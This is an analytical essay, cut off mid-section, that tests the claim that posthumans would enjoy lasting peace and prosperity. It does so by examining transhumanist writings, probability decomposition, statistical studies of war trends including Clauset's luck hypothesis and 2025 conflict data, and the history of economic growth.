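# Would a posthuman future bring lasting peace and prosperity? How to weigh the evidence

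## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Transhumanists hope that medicine, genetics, nanotechnology and computing will let people live far longer, think far better and feel far happier than anyone does now. Posthumans would be beings who had gone well past present human limits. Some transhumanists and technologists predict, or seem to predict, that posthumans would live in lasting peace and plenty.

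That prediction is hard to assess as it stands. It combines several claims in vague terms, and some of the writers credited with it never made it.

Transhumanism does not commit anyone to the claim that a posthuman future would bring lasting peace and prosperity. Max More, in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, calls it "a little daring" to write of "the" philosophy of transhumanism because views within the movement differ, though he finds large agreement among the definitions. The formal definition in Bostrom (2014), *Introduction—The transhumanist FAQ*, affirms the "possibility and desirability" of fundamentally improving the human condition through applied reason. The transhumanist beliefs that Bostrom lists in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* concern policy: enhancement technologies should be widely available, individuals should have broad discretion over which of them to use, and parents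 should normally have the right to choose enhancements for their future children. A person could agree with all of this and still expect constant war in the twenty-second century.

### What counts as a posthuman

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one capacity that greatly exceeds the most any current human could attain without new technological means. He considers three capacities: healthspan, cognition and emotion. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition includes memory and reasoning, as well as special faculties for things like music, humour and mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond to situations and other people with appropriate feelings.

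A population needs only one enhanced capacity to count as posthuman on this definition. If people stayed vigorous to the age of 300 but otherwise had the memory, greed and temper of people today, they would qualify, and their long health would be no reason to expect them to be peaceful. Greater cognition could help people wage war as well as negotiate peace. Of the three capacities, only emotion directly concerns how people treat one another, and even there Bostrom's sketch of becoming posthuman is modest. Early in the story, his protagonist can still get angry when anger is justified, and sets up a local chapter of a non-profit that draws attention to political prisoners, so governments in that world still jail their opponents.

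The definition also doesn't say how many posthumans there must be, so one enhanced person in a clinic would satisfy it. For the claim about peace, a posthuman future has to be one in which posthumans are numerous or powerful enough that their conduct determines whether there is war.

### What the optimists wrote

Bostrom is probably the writer readers most associate with posthuman utopia, but he does not forecast it. *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) is an invitation from a posthuman narrator, who urges present-day humans to secure life against ageing and disease, expand cognition and elevate well-being. The words "peace" and "prosperity" appear once each, in the greeting, where the narrator hopes the letter finds its reader enjoying both. The narrator is only "one of your possible futures", has "no timetable or roadmap", and declines to advise on politics while granting that politics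 may be decisive. He also fears that the pursuit of Utopia will bring out the worst in people.

Bostrom's philosophical paper defends two equally careful theses: that some possible posthuman ways of being would be very good, and that it could be very good for humans to become posthuman. He stresses that other posthuman lives could be wretched. He sorts objections to posthumanity into five levels. Level 0 is the objection that nobody can create posthumans, and level 1 is that the attempt would cost or risk too much. Level 2 covers bad consequences for society, such as inequality, discrimination and conflict between humans and posthumans. Levels 3 and 4 concern whether posthuman lives would be worse than human ones, and whether present humans could benefit from becoming posthuman. Bostrom argues about levels 3 and 4 and expressly sets the rest aside. Peace and shared wealth belong to level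 2, so one of the best-known defences of becoming posthuman contains no argument for the claim at issue.

Bostrom's other writings follow the same pattern. *What is transhumanism* concludes that there is "at least a serious possibility" of something precious beyond the human sphere, and treats this as a reason to find out. The later *Deep Utopia* supposes a "solved world" in order to ask what would give life meaning there, which is different from expecting such a world.

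The words "world peace" and "universal prosperity" come from a more official source, the 2002 report *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge edited the report, which covers the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, and the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce sponsored it. It says that the twenty-first century "could end in world peace, universal prosperity" and a higher level of compassion and accomplishment, though people remember this as a promise. The preceding clause, about technological convergence as a framework for human convergence, also uses "could". Many readers would have met the line in The New Atlantis' *Carried Away with Convergence*, which quotes it with both uses of "could" intact and then adds that the report "predicts" it. In a nearby quotation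 about a golden age, the article has "will" in square brackets, which usually means that an editor has replaced the original wording.

Other readers took the report in the same spirit. The columnist Dan Farber recommended it in August 2002 as an important document, but objected, according to the Foresight Institute's *Report sparks technology utopia dialog*, that solving all the world's problems by convergence took a large stretch of the imagination. Farber was arguing with a promise, and on peace the editors had made none. To refute "could", a critic would have to show that world peace by 2100 is impossible, which nobody can do. For the same reason the sentence gives no help with how likely peace is. (The report also contains predictions with dates, which one can check.)

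Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and researcher at Google, goes further in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He predicts that around 2045 people will merge with artificial intelligence and multiply their mental capacity many million times, a point he calls the Singularity. He reasons from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He estimates that, after inflation, a dollar in the early 2020s bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. He expects cheap computing to yield "enormous material abundance", then mastery over ageing, and finally the extension of the brain.

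His forecast for society is conditional. If people meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, he writes, by 2045 they will have transformed life on earth profoundly for the better, but if they fail, "our very survival is in question". He adds that nobody can say with confidence what life after the Singularity will be like. On the book's jacket, the publisher drops the condition, as happened with the 2002 report, and describes him as arguing that "we can and will" bring about the transformation.

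A forecast with such a condition is difficult to test. If 2045 turns out badly, the forecaster can reply that people failed to meet the challenges. Testing it requires an estimate of how likely people are to meet them, and Kurzweil's introduction gives none. The problem is greatest for the sharing of wealth. A review for the Cato Institute reports his view that abundance will let society support a deeper safety net for workers who cannot retrain. But even if society could afford this, voters and governments might not choose to pay for it. David Honigmann, who reviewed the book for *The Spectator*, complains that Kurzweil is "a master of all sciences except politics" and that he dismisses the worry that rich elites would hoard the gains.

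Pearce comes closest to a flat prediction. He describes *The Hedonistic Imperative*, his online manifesto, as a mixture of "far-fetched utopian advocacy" and "cold-headed social-scientific prediction", and Bostrom writes in *What Is Transhumanism?* that Pearce "advocates and predicts". Pearce predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will eradicate the biological basis of suffering over the next thousand years or so. In one version of the abstract, in BLTC Research's *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he expects the last unpleasant experience on the planet "probably well before the end of the third millennium" and guesses that it will be a minor pain in some obscure marine invertebrate.

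This is of limited use for two reasons. First, Pearce also writes that adopting or rejecting the programme will be a matter of social policy, and if people can reject it, it is not destined to happen. Second, his subject is suffering, and he makes no forecast about war or income in setting out the programme. He insists that the happy descendants he envisages would be more driven than people today, because enhanced dopamine function (dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system) strengthens the motive to act and widens the range of things worth pursuing. But beings who pursue many goals energetically may still come into conflict.

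None of these writers claims in these works that posthumans will enjoy lasting peace and shared wealth. The popular claim combines Pearce's certainty, Kurzweil's abundance and the words "peace" and "prosperity" from the 2002 report, but leaves out the qualifications. It may still be true and deserves a proper test, but anyone who defends it will have to supply most of the argument.

### Four claims in one

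The composite contains four parts:

- A: a posthuman future arrives.
- B: that future is peaceful.
- C: its wealth is widely shared.
- D: the peace and the shared wealth both last.

The probability of the whole is a product in which each factor takes the earlier parts as given:

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

The "given" matters because the parts affect one another. Shared wealth might remove a motive for war, and a war would probably destroy wealth, so C is more likely in a peaceful world than in a violent one. Someone who estimated the four chances separately and multiplied them would miss this and could get a very inaccurate result.

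The full product is the unconditional claim. Take away the first factor and what remains is the conditional claim: that peace and prosperity would follow *if* a posthuman future arrives, whether or not it will. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that a reader gives A a chance of 50% and each of the other three factors 80%. The conditional claim then has a probability of about 51% and the unconditional claim about 26%.

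People often argue past each other because one has the conditional claim in mind and the other the unconditional one. A biologist who thinks radical life extension will never work is disputing A, Bostrom's level 0, not the conditional claim. Most of Kurzweil's evidence about the price of computing also concerns A, which it supports. If AI passes a strict Turing test (holding a written conversation that judges cannot tell from a human's) by 2029, as he has forecast since 1999, that will support his timetable but provide almost no evidence about whether posthumans would keep the peace.

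Even a high probability of peace given posthumans would not show that posthumans cause peace. Peace might have been just as likely without them. Or posthumans might only be able to appear where states have already avoided nuclear war for a long time, in which case posthuman worlds would tend to be peaceful for reasons that have little to do with what posthumans are like. Anyone who recommends enhancement as a route to peace needs to compare how likely peace is with and without posthumans.

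### Which peace, and which prosperity

"Peace" has at least three readings, and some are much harder to satisfy than others. The least demanding is the absence of great-power war on the scale of the world wars. The world has had that since 1945, a period known as the long peace, and posthumans would satisfy this reading by extending it. A stricter reading is the absence of all war. A workable measure is state-based conflict, meaning armed conflict in which at least one side is a government and at least 25 people die in battle in a year. By that measure, a single small insurgency anywhere breaks the peace. The most demanding reading is little violence of any kind, including murder, massacre and violence in the home. This reading needs a stated threshold, since a large population is unlikely ever to reach zero.

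The same decades can look like success or failure depending on which wars are counted. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2011), in *A History of Violence*, holds that violence has declined over long stretches of time and that the present may be the most peaceful era in our species' history. But the Long Now Foundation (2012), summarising his argument, notes that in the most recent phase colonial wars ended while "civil wars did flare up". An optimist who counts wars between great powers and a sceptic who counts civil wars may therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether the world has become more peaceful.

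The definition of peace must also specify whose violence counts. Bostrom's level 2 mentions conflict between humans and posthumans. If the definition covered only violence among posthumans, a world where they had killed everyone else would count as peaceful.

Prosperity can also be measured in several ways. Output per person is the easiest to measure, but it can rise without most people gaining anything. Suppose ten people each have an income of 10, and one person's income rises to 910 while the others' stay the same. Average income has risen tenfold, but the worst off still have 10. Since the claim is about widely *shared* wealth, output per person cannot settle it alone, and the income of the poorest is more relevant. Here too, the optimist must decide whether the worst off include unenhanced humans, as they presumably would.

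Well-being is distinct from wealth. Pearce relies on the "hedonic treadmill", the idea that people drift back to their usual level of happiness after good fortune. He concludes that economic and political reforms can't do much for happiness until biotechnology changes that usual level. If he is right, a posthuman society could be far richer than ours but no happier, or poor but very happy. Anyone who predicts "prosperity" has to say which of these societies would count as prosperous.

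### How long is lasting?

"Lasting" also needs a number of years. The chance that a condition such as peace lasts that long depends on its yearly risk, which is the chance that it breaks down in a given year, provided it has lasted until then. If the yearly risk is r and stays constant, the chance that the condition survives n years is (1 − r)ⁿ, so even a small risk adds up over time. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, peace has about a 92% chance of lasting an 80-year lifetime but only about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

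| Yearly risk | 100 unbroken years | 1,000 unbroken years | 10,000 unbroken years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically nil |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Conversely, someone who is 90% confident of a thousand years of peace must believe that the average yearly risk of a breakdown is roughly 0.01%, or one breakdown in about 9,500 years. That is a very strong claim about any political order, and few people who speak of lasting peace would put it that way.

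The claim also requires peace and shared prosperity to last together. If each had an independent 0.1% risk of ending every year, the chance that both survived a thousand years would be about 14%. Real risks may be linked, and they may change over time. If the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough, the chance of survival can stay high indefinitely. An optimist about the very long run has to argue for such a decline, because any constant risk, however small, would eventually end peace or prosperity.

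Once these choices are made, we can state versions of the claim that evidence could count for or against. A weak version might be that if posthumans come to hold most of the world's power, no great-power war will break out in the following 100 years, and output per person will stay above today's level. A strong version might be that in the same circumstances there will be very little violence of any kind for 1,000 years, and the worst off, enhanced or not, will live well throughout. Good evidence for the weak version may give almost no support to the strong one.

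### Evidence about beings that do not exist

No one has observed a posthuman, and some transhumanists doubt that people could picture one. Chimpanzees cannot grasp human ambitions, philosophies or the complexity of human society. Bostrom suggests in *Transhumanist Values* that humans may be equally unable to form a realistic intuitive understanding of posthuman thoughts, concerns and social relations. If so, vivid pictures of posthuman harmony or tyranny deserve little weight. Inference can still be useful, however, and four kinds of evidence are available.

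Optimists most often cite past trends. AI for Good's *The future is better than you think* summarises a talk in which Kurzweil cited a halving, roughly, of extreme poverty over some twenty years, along with rising literacy, life expectancy and GDP, as grounds for expecting a much better future. Pinker's decline of violence is the same type of evidence. These trends show that large improvement is possible among humans, and roughly how fast it has happened. They carry over to posthumans only if their causes do. Pearce himself calls it "easy but unwarranted" to extend past and present trends into the indefinite future. He is attacking the assumption that descendants must suffer because their ancestors did, but his warning applies equally to the assumption that violence must keep falling because it has fallen so far.

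Causal mechanisms are therefore important. The Long Now summary attributes the recent spread of peace largely to the decline of ideology and to the growth of democracy, trade and international organisations. It also describes a "circle of empathy" that widened from the family to the tribe, the nation and eventually other species. We can ask whether each of these causes depends on human nature. Trade discourages war when both sides gain more by exchange than by seizure. That should hold for any beings who want things and can compare gains and losses, unless one side becomes strong enough to seize what it wants with little risk. Empathy is part of human psychology, and enhancement might strengthen, weaken or remove it. So we can use mechanisms to reason about beings who do not exist yet, which we cannot do from trends alone. But we can usually infer the direction of an effect and seldom its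 size, and when one cause favours peace and another favours war, we may not be able to tell which will prevail.

One way to get a starting estimate is to choose a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, and see how often the outcome occurred. For posthumans the class might be earlier technologies whose promoters promised peace, or societies that gained a great advantage over their neighbours. Bostrom's letter contains a less favourable candidate, the historical quest for utopia. Its imagined reader asks whether that quest has not been "a dangerous folly and an incitement to mischief", and the narrator replies that this is not a bad way to think about it. Each class would give a different rate, and none includes a posthuman. The rate is therefore a starting point that further argument should adjust, but an optimist who wants to move it a long way needs a correspondingly good argument.

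The last kind of evidence is the forecasters' own records. In the same talk Kurzweil said that he had made 147 predictions and that 86% of them were correct to the year. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which shares its title with a better-known essay by Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, gives the same figure as his own estimate from 2010 and adds that some independent estimates were much lower, so the score evidently depends on who is judging. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. That success is a reason to listen to him about what machines will be able to do, but it is little evidence of skill at predicting politics, including whether powerful beings will share their wealth and refrain from attacking one another.

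## Testing the promise of peace against the record of war

The most common argument for posthuman peace is that violence has fallen as societies have grown richer and more capable, so it should fall further among posthumans, who would be richer and more capable still. This argument works only if violence has really fallen and not just paused, if something that comes with wealth and capability caused the fall, and if that cause would keep working among beings quite unlike us. Most of the research concerns only whether violence has fallen, and experts disagree even about that.

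Pinker makes the broadest case that violence has declined. In his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, he reported declines, with interruptions, in every kind of violence he managed to analyse. But Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm* that his case about war concentrates on two recent periods, the long peace and the "New Peace" after the Cold War. His argument about war therefore rests on about eighty years of history, although his argument as a whole seems to draw on thousands.

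The historian John Gaddis introduced the phrase "long peace" in 1986 to describe the absence of all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union since 1945. He was astonished that they had avoided it despite many provocations. In his account, the same four decades had brought an unprecedented build-up of arms, a series of devastating limited wars and a great deal of revolutionary and ethnic violence.

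Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett (2006), in *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle*, used revised figures for 1900 to 2002 and found that the risk fell significantly after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. The leading sceptics accept that battle deaths have fallen since 1945, but they doubt that the fall reflects a change in what makes wars break out and grow, because it could be due to chance.

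### Could the long peace be luck?

Luck is a serious possible explanation for a peaceful period. War sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, very large wars account for much of the total deaths, so a period that happens to miss one will look very peaceful. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 7,900 battle deaths for wars between states since 1823, compared with 16,634,907 for the Second World War.

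The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this explanation in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and again in the book chapter *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He asked whether a mid-twentieth-century model by the meteorologist and pacifist Lewis Fry Richardson could account for the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War dataset. The dataset includes wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

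In Richardson's model, wars break out at random at a constant average rate, so a quiet year does not change the risk of war in the next. Their sizes follow a power law that also stays the same over time, in which the probability of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to x^(−α). Clauset estimated α at 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The chance that a war exceeds a given size x is then proportional to x^(−0.53), so about 30% of the wars that reach 7,061 deaths would reach ten times that number and about 9% would reach a hundred times. In the historical record, a new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars and the sizes of the larger ones do not differ detectably from what the model would produce.

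Clauset then looked at large wars, which he defined as the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen of these began in 1823–1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five in 1940–2003, or one every 12.8 years, about half the earlier rate. To see how often chance alone would produce such a lull, he simulated many alternative histories. Each kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the real list of sizes. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch of 64 years or more with no more than five large wars. About 11% contained a stretch as violent as 1914–1939, when ten large wars began. So even if the underlying pattern of war had not changed, a quiet spell like the one after 1940 would be more likely than not.

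He also asked how long the quiet would have to last before luck became an implausible explanation. If large wars continued at a rate of one every 12.8 years, it would take about another century from 2003. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would take only a few decades less.

The 62% is the chance of such a lull if nothing changed, not the chance that nothing changed. The statistician Nils Lid Hjort replied in *Towards a More Peaceful World* (2018) that Clauset had merely not yet rejected the hypothesis of no change. Because the test would need until about 2100 to detect a halving, it is weak evidence about whether one has already happened. Clauset grants that 95 wars are a small sample and that he cannot rule out a change, though he thinks the data do rule out a dramatic one. At the average rate for the whole period, the 64 years from 1940 should have had eight or nine large wars. There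 were five, so the case for a decline in these data rests on a shortfall of three or four wars.

Clauset's figure also counts lulls anywhere in the record. That is fair if people noticed the long peace first and chose its starting date afterwards. But someone with a separate reason to expect a change in the 1940s, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, would look only at the years from 1940. If large wars arrived at random at their average rate, the chance of five or fewer in those years would be roughly 15%. Luck fits the record less well by this test, but the test is far from ruling it out.

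### A thousand years at the old rate

If nothing has changed, Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. The chance of a century without one is 57%, and the chance of ten such centuries in a row is 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%.

A 43% risk per century is about 0.56% a year. For a 90% chance of a thousand years without one of these wars, the yearly risk would have to be 0.01%, so posthumans would have to make them roughly fifty times rarer. Halving the risk, as optimists believe has happened since 1940, would raise that chance only from about 0.4% to about 6%.

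This extrapolates a model of 181 years to a thousand, so it isn't a forecast. Still, even if the trend since 1940 is real, lasting peace would be very unlikely if war continued at its present level. The optimist needs a reason to expect that a posthuman future would bring further large reductions in war.

### Very large wars over two thousand years

Looking further back is one way to learn more about rare events. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, assembled 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 casualties each, from Boudicca's revolt in AD 60 to the war against Islamic State. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied widely, with a mean deviation of 114 years. If such conflicts occur at random and the danger stays the same, there is about a 52% chance of going sixty years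 without one.

They also argue that historical averages understate the danger, because the worst possible war has probably not happened yet. Their distribution has such a heavy tail that a standard fit gives war an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. After they impose that limit, the average size of a large conflict is about twice the average in the historical record.

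Cirillo and Taleb sometimes claim more than their figures support. In their introduction they write that basic results already refute the idea of a more peaceful world. Later they write that the data are neither for nor against a structural change, which is the conclusion the figures justify. The older figures are also very uncertain. Their main estimate for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is 13 million deaths, but they concede that the true number could be a tenth of that. Even so, their estimate of the tail barely changes when they vary the death tolls or delete some of the wars, so the warning about very large wars is better supported than any claim about the trend.

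### Evidence that something did change

Other statisticians have looked for a change directly. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, used a method that splits a series into segments wherever the split improves the fit by more than a set penalty. They did not specify the number or timing of the changes in advance. They first tested the method on artificial data with known changes, and then gave most credence to dates they found under two different penalties.

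They found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and signs of others in the 1830s and around 1994. Their data included civil and colonial wars, which Clauset left out. They found no change in the subset of wars in which no state took part, which is some reassurance that the method doesn't turn up changes everywhere.

This does support the long peace, but it fits poorly with the argument from trend. The pattern of war changed for the worse around 1910 and for the better around 1950. On this reading, the first half of the twentieth century was an unusually violent period that then ended. That differs from a long decline driven by growing wealth, because Europe was far richer and more capable in 1910 than in 1830. And if the pattern changes a few times every two centuries, a peaceful period may be real and still end.

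Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, also found a change in wars between states, most likely in 1950. Hjort says in Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. The same group had earlier calculated a date of 1965, which Pinker welcomed, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The change can be real without a precise date, but its cause is hard to identify when the candidate dates span thirty years. A more recent analysis, *Pi-Change* (2026), also favours a long peace or a "great violence" before it. It is weaker as independent evidence because its algorithm started by assuming that changes in 1914 and 1939 were likely.

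Spagat and colleagues criticise the data Clauset used, the Correlates of War list of interstate wars. For the years up to 1913, the list includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states, so it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. It also shows China at peace until 1884, long after the Opium Wars. The list leaves out the American, Russian and Chinese civil wars, and it probably gives more than twice the true number of battle deaths for the Iran–Iraq war. Most of these errors make the past look more peaceful than it was, or the present look less peaceful than it is.

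Their alternative is Project Mars, a dataset of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, each with at least 500 battlefield deaths, whether or not the fighters belonged to recognised states. In this dataset, wars begin much less often after 1950. Clauset and colleagues nevertheless used the Correlates of War list again in 2025, describing it as comprehensive and well scrutinised. The Project Mars result is also limited, because it covers only conventional wars up to 2011 and because a series that starts in 1800, just before the Napoleonic Wars, will tend to show a decline.

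The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that better medicine now saves soldiers from wounds that would once have killed them, so battle deaths can fall without any fall in fighting. Spagat and colleagues accept the effect but count it as part of the decline, since saving lives makes war less deadly. The distinction could matter a great deal for posthumans. If they were very hard to kill, they might fight constantly and lose almost nobody, and their world would look peaceful if judged by battle deaths.

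### Deaths, or deaths per person?

Some of the disagreement comes from whether to divide war deaths by world population. A war that killed a million people would have killed 56 of every 100,000 people in 1914, when the world had about 1.8 billion people, but 14 of every 100,000 in 2015, when it had 7.2 billion.

van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, shows how much can turn on this. He took 570 civil and interstate wars from 1816 to 2007 and, for each possible turning point, estimated the probability that wars became less severe afterwards. With raw deaths the average probability never rose above 0.37. When he divided by world population, it passed 0.66, his threshold for calling a decline likely, in 1940 and stayed above it, with 1947 the most likely turning point. The wars and the method were the same, but the conclusion changed.

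The case for dividing war deaths by population is that it approximates the risk to an average person. Someone choosing which century to live in would care about that risk, not about how many other people were alive. Van Weezel adds that wars have not grown more severe even though the population has grown enormously.

Clauset objects that the division assumes every additional person adds equally to violence, wherever they live. On that assumption, doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen bloodier. He sees little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. Because population has risen so fast, dividing by it nearly always produces an apparent decline, even if wars haven't changed. Cirillo and Taleb add a moral objection from the psychologist Robert Epstein, who asks why anyone should be satisfied with a merely relative decrease. Scaling by population also inflates ancient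 wars, which in their data cuts the average gap between five-million-death conflicts from 93 years to 35.

Some results don't depend on whether deaths are scaled. Fagan and colleagues found changes around 1910 and 1950 with both raw and scaled deaths, and Spagat and colleagues found a decline in raw deaths that was stronger after scaling.

The right measure of war depends on which version of the posthuman claim is being tested. Deaths per person suit a promise that individuals will be safe from violence. They can't test a promise that no great-power war will break out, because a single such war would break that promise whatever its death rate. A very large future population would also make the rate misleading. Hardly anyone would call it peace if a war killed 73 million posthumans (Cirillo and Taleb's figure for the Second World War), but in a population of a trillion the death rate would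 be only about 7 per 100,000.

### The record up to 2025

Most of these datasets end between 2003 and 2015, and the years since have been violent. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) keeps the standard count of armed conflicts. According to Uppsala University's announcement of the program's 2025 figures, there were 65 state-based conflicts that year, the most since the series began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record. About 244,600 people died in organised violence of all kinds.

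| Measure | 2025 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| State-based conflicts | 65 | Highest since 1946 |
| Conflicts between states | 8 | 4 in 2024, 2 in 2023 |
| Conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths | 13 | Highest since 1992 |
| Deaths from one-sided violence against civilians | 76,500 | 14,200 in 2024 |
| Conflicts in which no state took part | 75 | 79 in 2024 |
| Deaths in those non-state conflicts | 14,500 | Lowest since 2013 |

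Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, PRIO's annual overview, uses the same data but gives a total of more than 255,000 deaths. DW's report on her study, *'Conflict Trends': Civil wars, international fights hit high* (2026), gives about 245,000, which matches Uppsala's figure. DW describes these as battle-related deaths, but the total includes deaths in non-state conflicts and the 76,500 civilians, many of whom died in massacres at El Fasher in Sudan. State-based conflict alone killed about 153,600 people, 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

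According to DW, only 1994 and 2021 were deadlier since the Cold War, and the last five years brought more deaths from fighting than the previous twenty. So Pinker's New Peace has reversed on most measures. The only improvements are small ones in non-state conflicts, and they came partly from Mexican drug cartels killing fewer people.

The long peace between the great powers has survived, and the death rate from war is still far below that of the 1940s. State-based conflict killed about 2 people per 100,000 in 2025, based on a world population of about 8.2 billion, while battle deaths in the Second World War averaged about 120 per 100,000 a year. The war in Ukraine does not by itself break Clauset's pattern. Its death toll is several times his threshold for a large war, but the pattern after 1940 includes one such war every 12.8 years on average.

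The rise in conflicts between states is still worrying, even though they make up only eight of the 65. Clauset and colleagues studied yearly changes in the intensity of fighting between 1946 and 2008. Annual deaths in a conflict were about as likely to rise tenfold as to fall tenfold. Civil wars tended to calm down once they became very large, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating. Each new interstate conflict therefore could become a very large war, even if it starts as a border clash.

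### Would the causes of peace hold among posthumans?

If the decline is real, whether it would continue depends on its causes. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, Pinker attributes it to the modern state, commerce and cosmopolitanism, which he argues have favoured empathy, self-control and reason over predation and revenge. The page introduces a project by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who concluded that the apparent decline is a statistical anomaly and so needs no such explanation.

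Nuclear deterrence is the obvious explanation for the absence of great-power war. If each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, neither gains by starting a war. Spagat and colleagues place the turning point in the Korean War of 1950–1953. North Korea tried to conquer the South, and then UN forces, mainly American and South Korean, tried to conquer the North. Both attempts ended in catastrophe, and the rivals learned to contain each other and keep their wars limited. But the Korean War itself came close to going nuclear and could easily have killed far more people.

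Among posthumans, deterrence would still require that no side could disarm its rival in a first strike, and that all sides feared destruction. Very long lives might strengthen it, since a person who expects to live a thousand years has more to lose. But better sensors and weapons might make a successful first strike possible, and beings who could restore themselves from a stored copy might not fear death much. Deterrence also makes war rarer but more destructive, so over a thousand years a single failure could do more harm than all the wars it had prevented.

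Trade could restrain posthumans from war as it does humans, but only while the partners need each other. If advanced manufacturing allowed each community to make whatever it wanted from local materials, breaking off trade would do little harm. Clauset also raises the possibility that forces for peace provoke their own opposition. Globalisation deepens economic ties, but it may also strengthen nationalism, which can increase the risk of war. In a posthuman world, a similar backlash could divide the enhanced from everyone else.

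Democracy is supposed to prevent war because the people who would fight and pay for it can vote out a leader who wants it. This works less well if machines do the fighting and the voters are too rich to notice the cost. A longer healthspan or a better memory would not guarantee that posthumans would favor democracy. If they ruled over unenhanced humans who had no vote, the people most exposed to a war might have no say in starting it. Democracies can also become autocracies, which Clauset lists among the ways the causes of peace could reverse.

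Stronger states suppress feuds and private armies, so they are a plausible cause of the long fall in murder. They are a much less convincing cause of peace between states, because no authority stands above the states themselves. Stronger states also make larger wars possible. Van Weezel notes that armies grew from 1859 as railways made it easier to mobilise men, and shrank after 1970 as guided missiles improved. States sometimes kill their own citizens too, as in the killings under Stalin and Mao that Cirillo and Taleb include in their list.

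A state can keep order among posthumans only while it is stronger than any person or group inside it. If enhancement were widespread, the police would be enhanced too, and the balance of power might not change. If a few individuals gained the means to kill millions, an ordinary state might be unable to stop them without watching everyone. A world government could in principle keep the peace between states, as states have between feuding families, but it would have to be strong enough to defeat any state, and its subjects would have no outside power to protect them if it became violent.

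## Testing the promise of prosperity against growth, wages and well-being

Optimists have firmer evidence for prosperity than for peace. For most of history nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Incomes began to grow around 1800, first in Britain and then across most of the world, and they have kept growing. The Maddison Project, which reconstructs past national incomes, estimates that world output per person rose from a little over $1,000 in 1820 to about $17,000 in 2022, adjusted for prices. The economic historian Michail Moatsos estimates that about three-quarters of people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, and the World Bank puts the share at about one in ten in 2025. Life expectancy at birth rose from about 29 years in 1800, according to the historian James Riley, to 73 in 2024, according to the United Nations. The early figures are rough and the methods differ, but no reasonable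 correction would remove changes of this size.

People before 1800 had better ploughs, crops and mills than their ancestors, but when food became more plentiful, more children survived, and the extra people used up most of the gain. A 2021 report from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, describes how this ended. For ten thousand years, more output led to more people, who produced more output in turn, so the world economy grew ever faster. In the late nineteenth century, more output stopped leading to more people because richer families began to have fewer children. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years.

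Growth has also been very uneven. Output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026).

### Did technology make life better before 1800?

Verdoux, himself a transhumanist, is one of the harshest critics of how transhumanists use this record. In *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (2009), he denies that history shows technology steadily improving human life. He thinks people should pursue enhancement anyway, because trying to give up dangerous technologies would be even riskier.

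Verdoux accuses Kurzweil of measuring progress from a convenient starting point. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil asked who would want to return to the short, poor and diseased lives that almost everyone led a couple of centuries ago. Verdoux replies by citing the anthropologist Mark Cohen's *Health and the Rise of Civilization* (1989). Cohen argued that European townspeople of the fourteenth to eighteenth centuries may have been among the worst-fed, sickest and shortest-lived people in history, so almost any later period looks good beside them. He concluded from skeletons, patterns of disease and studies of modern hunter-gatherers that health fell after people took up farming. Verdoux says it stayed low until roughly the mid-twentieth century, and that the recovery mostly reached well-off people in the industrial West.

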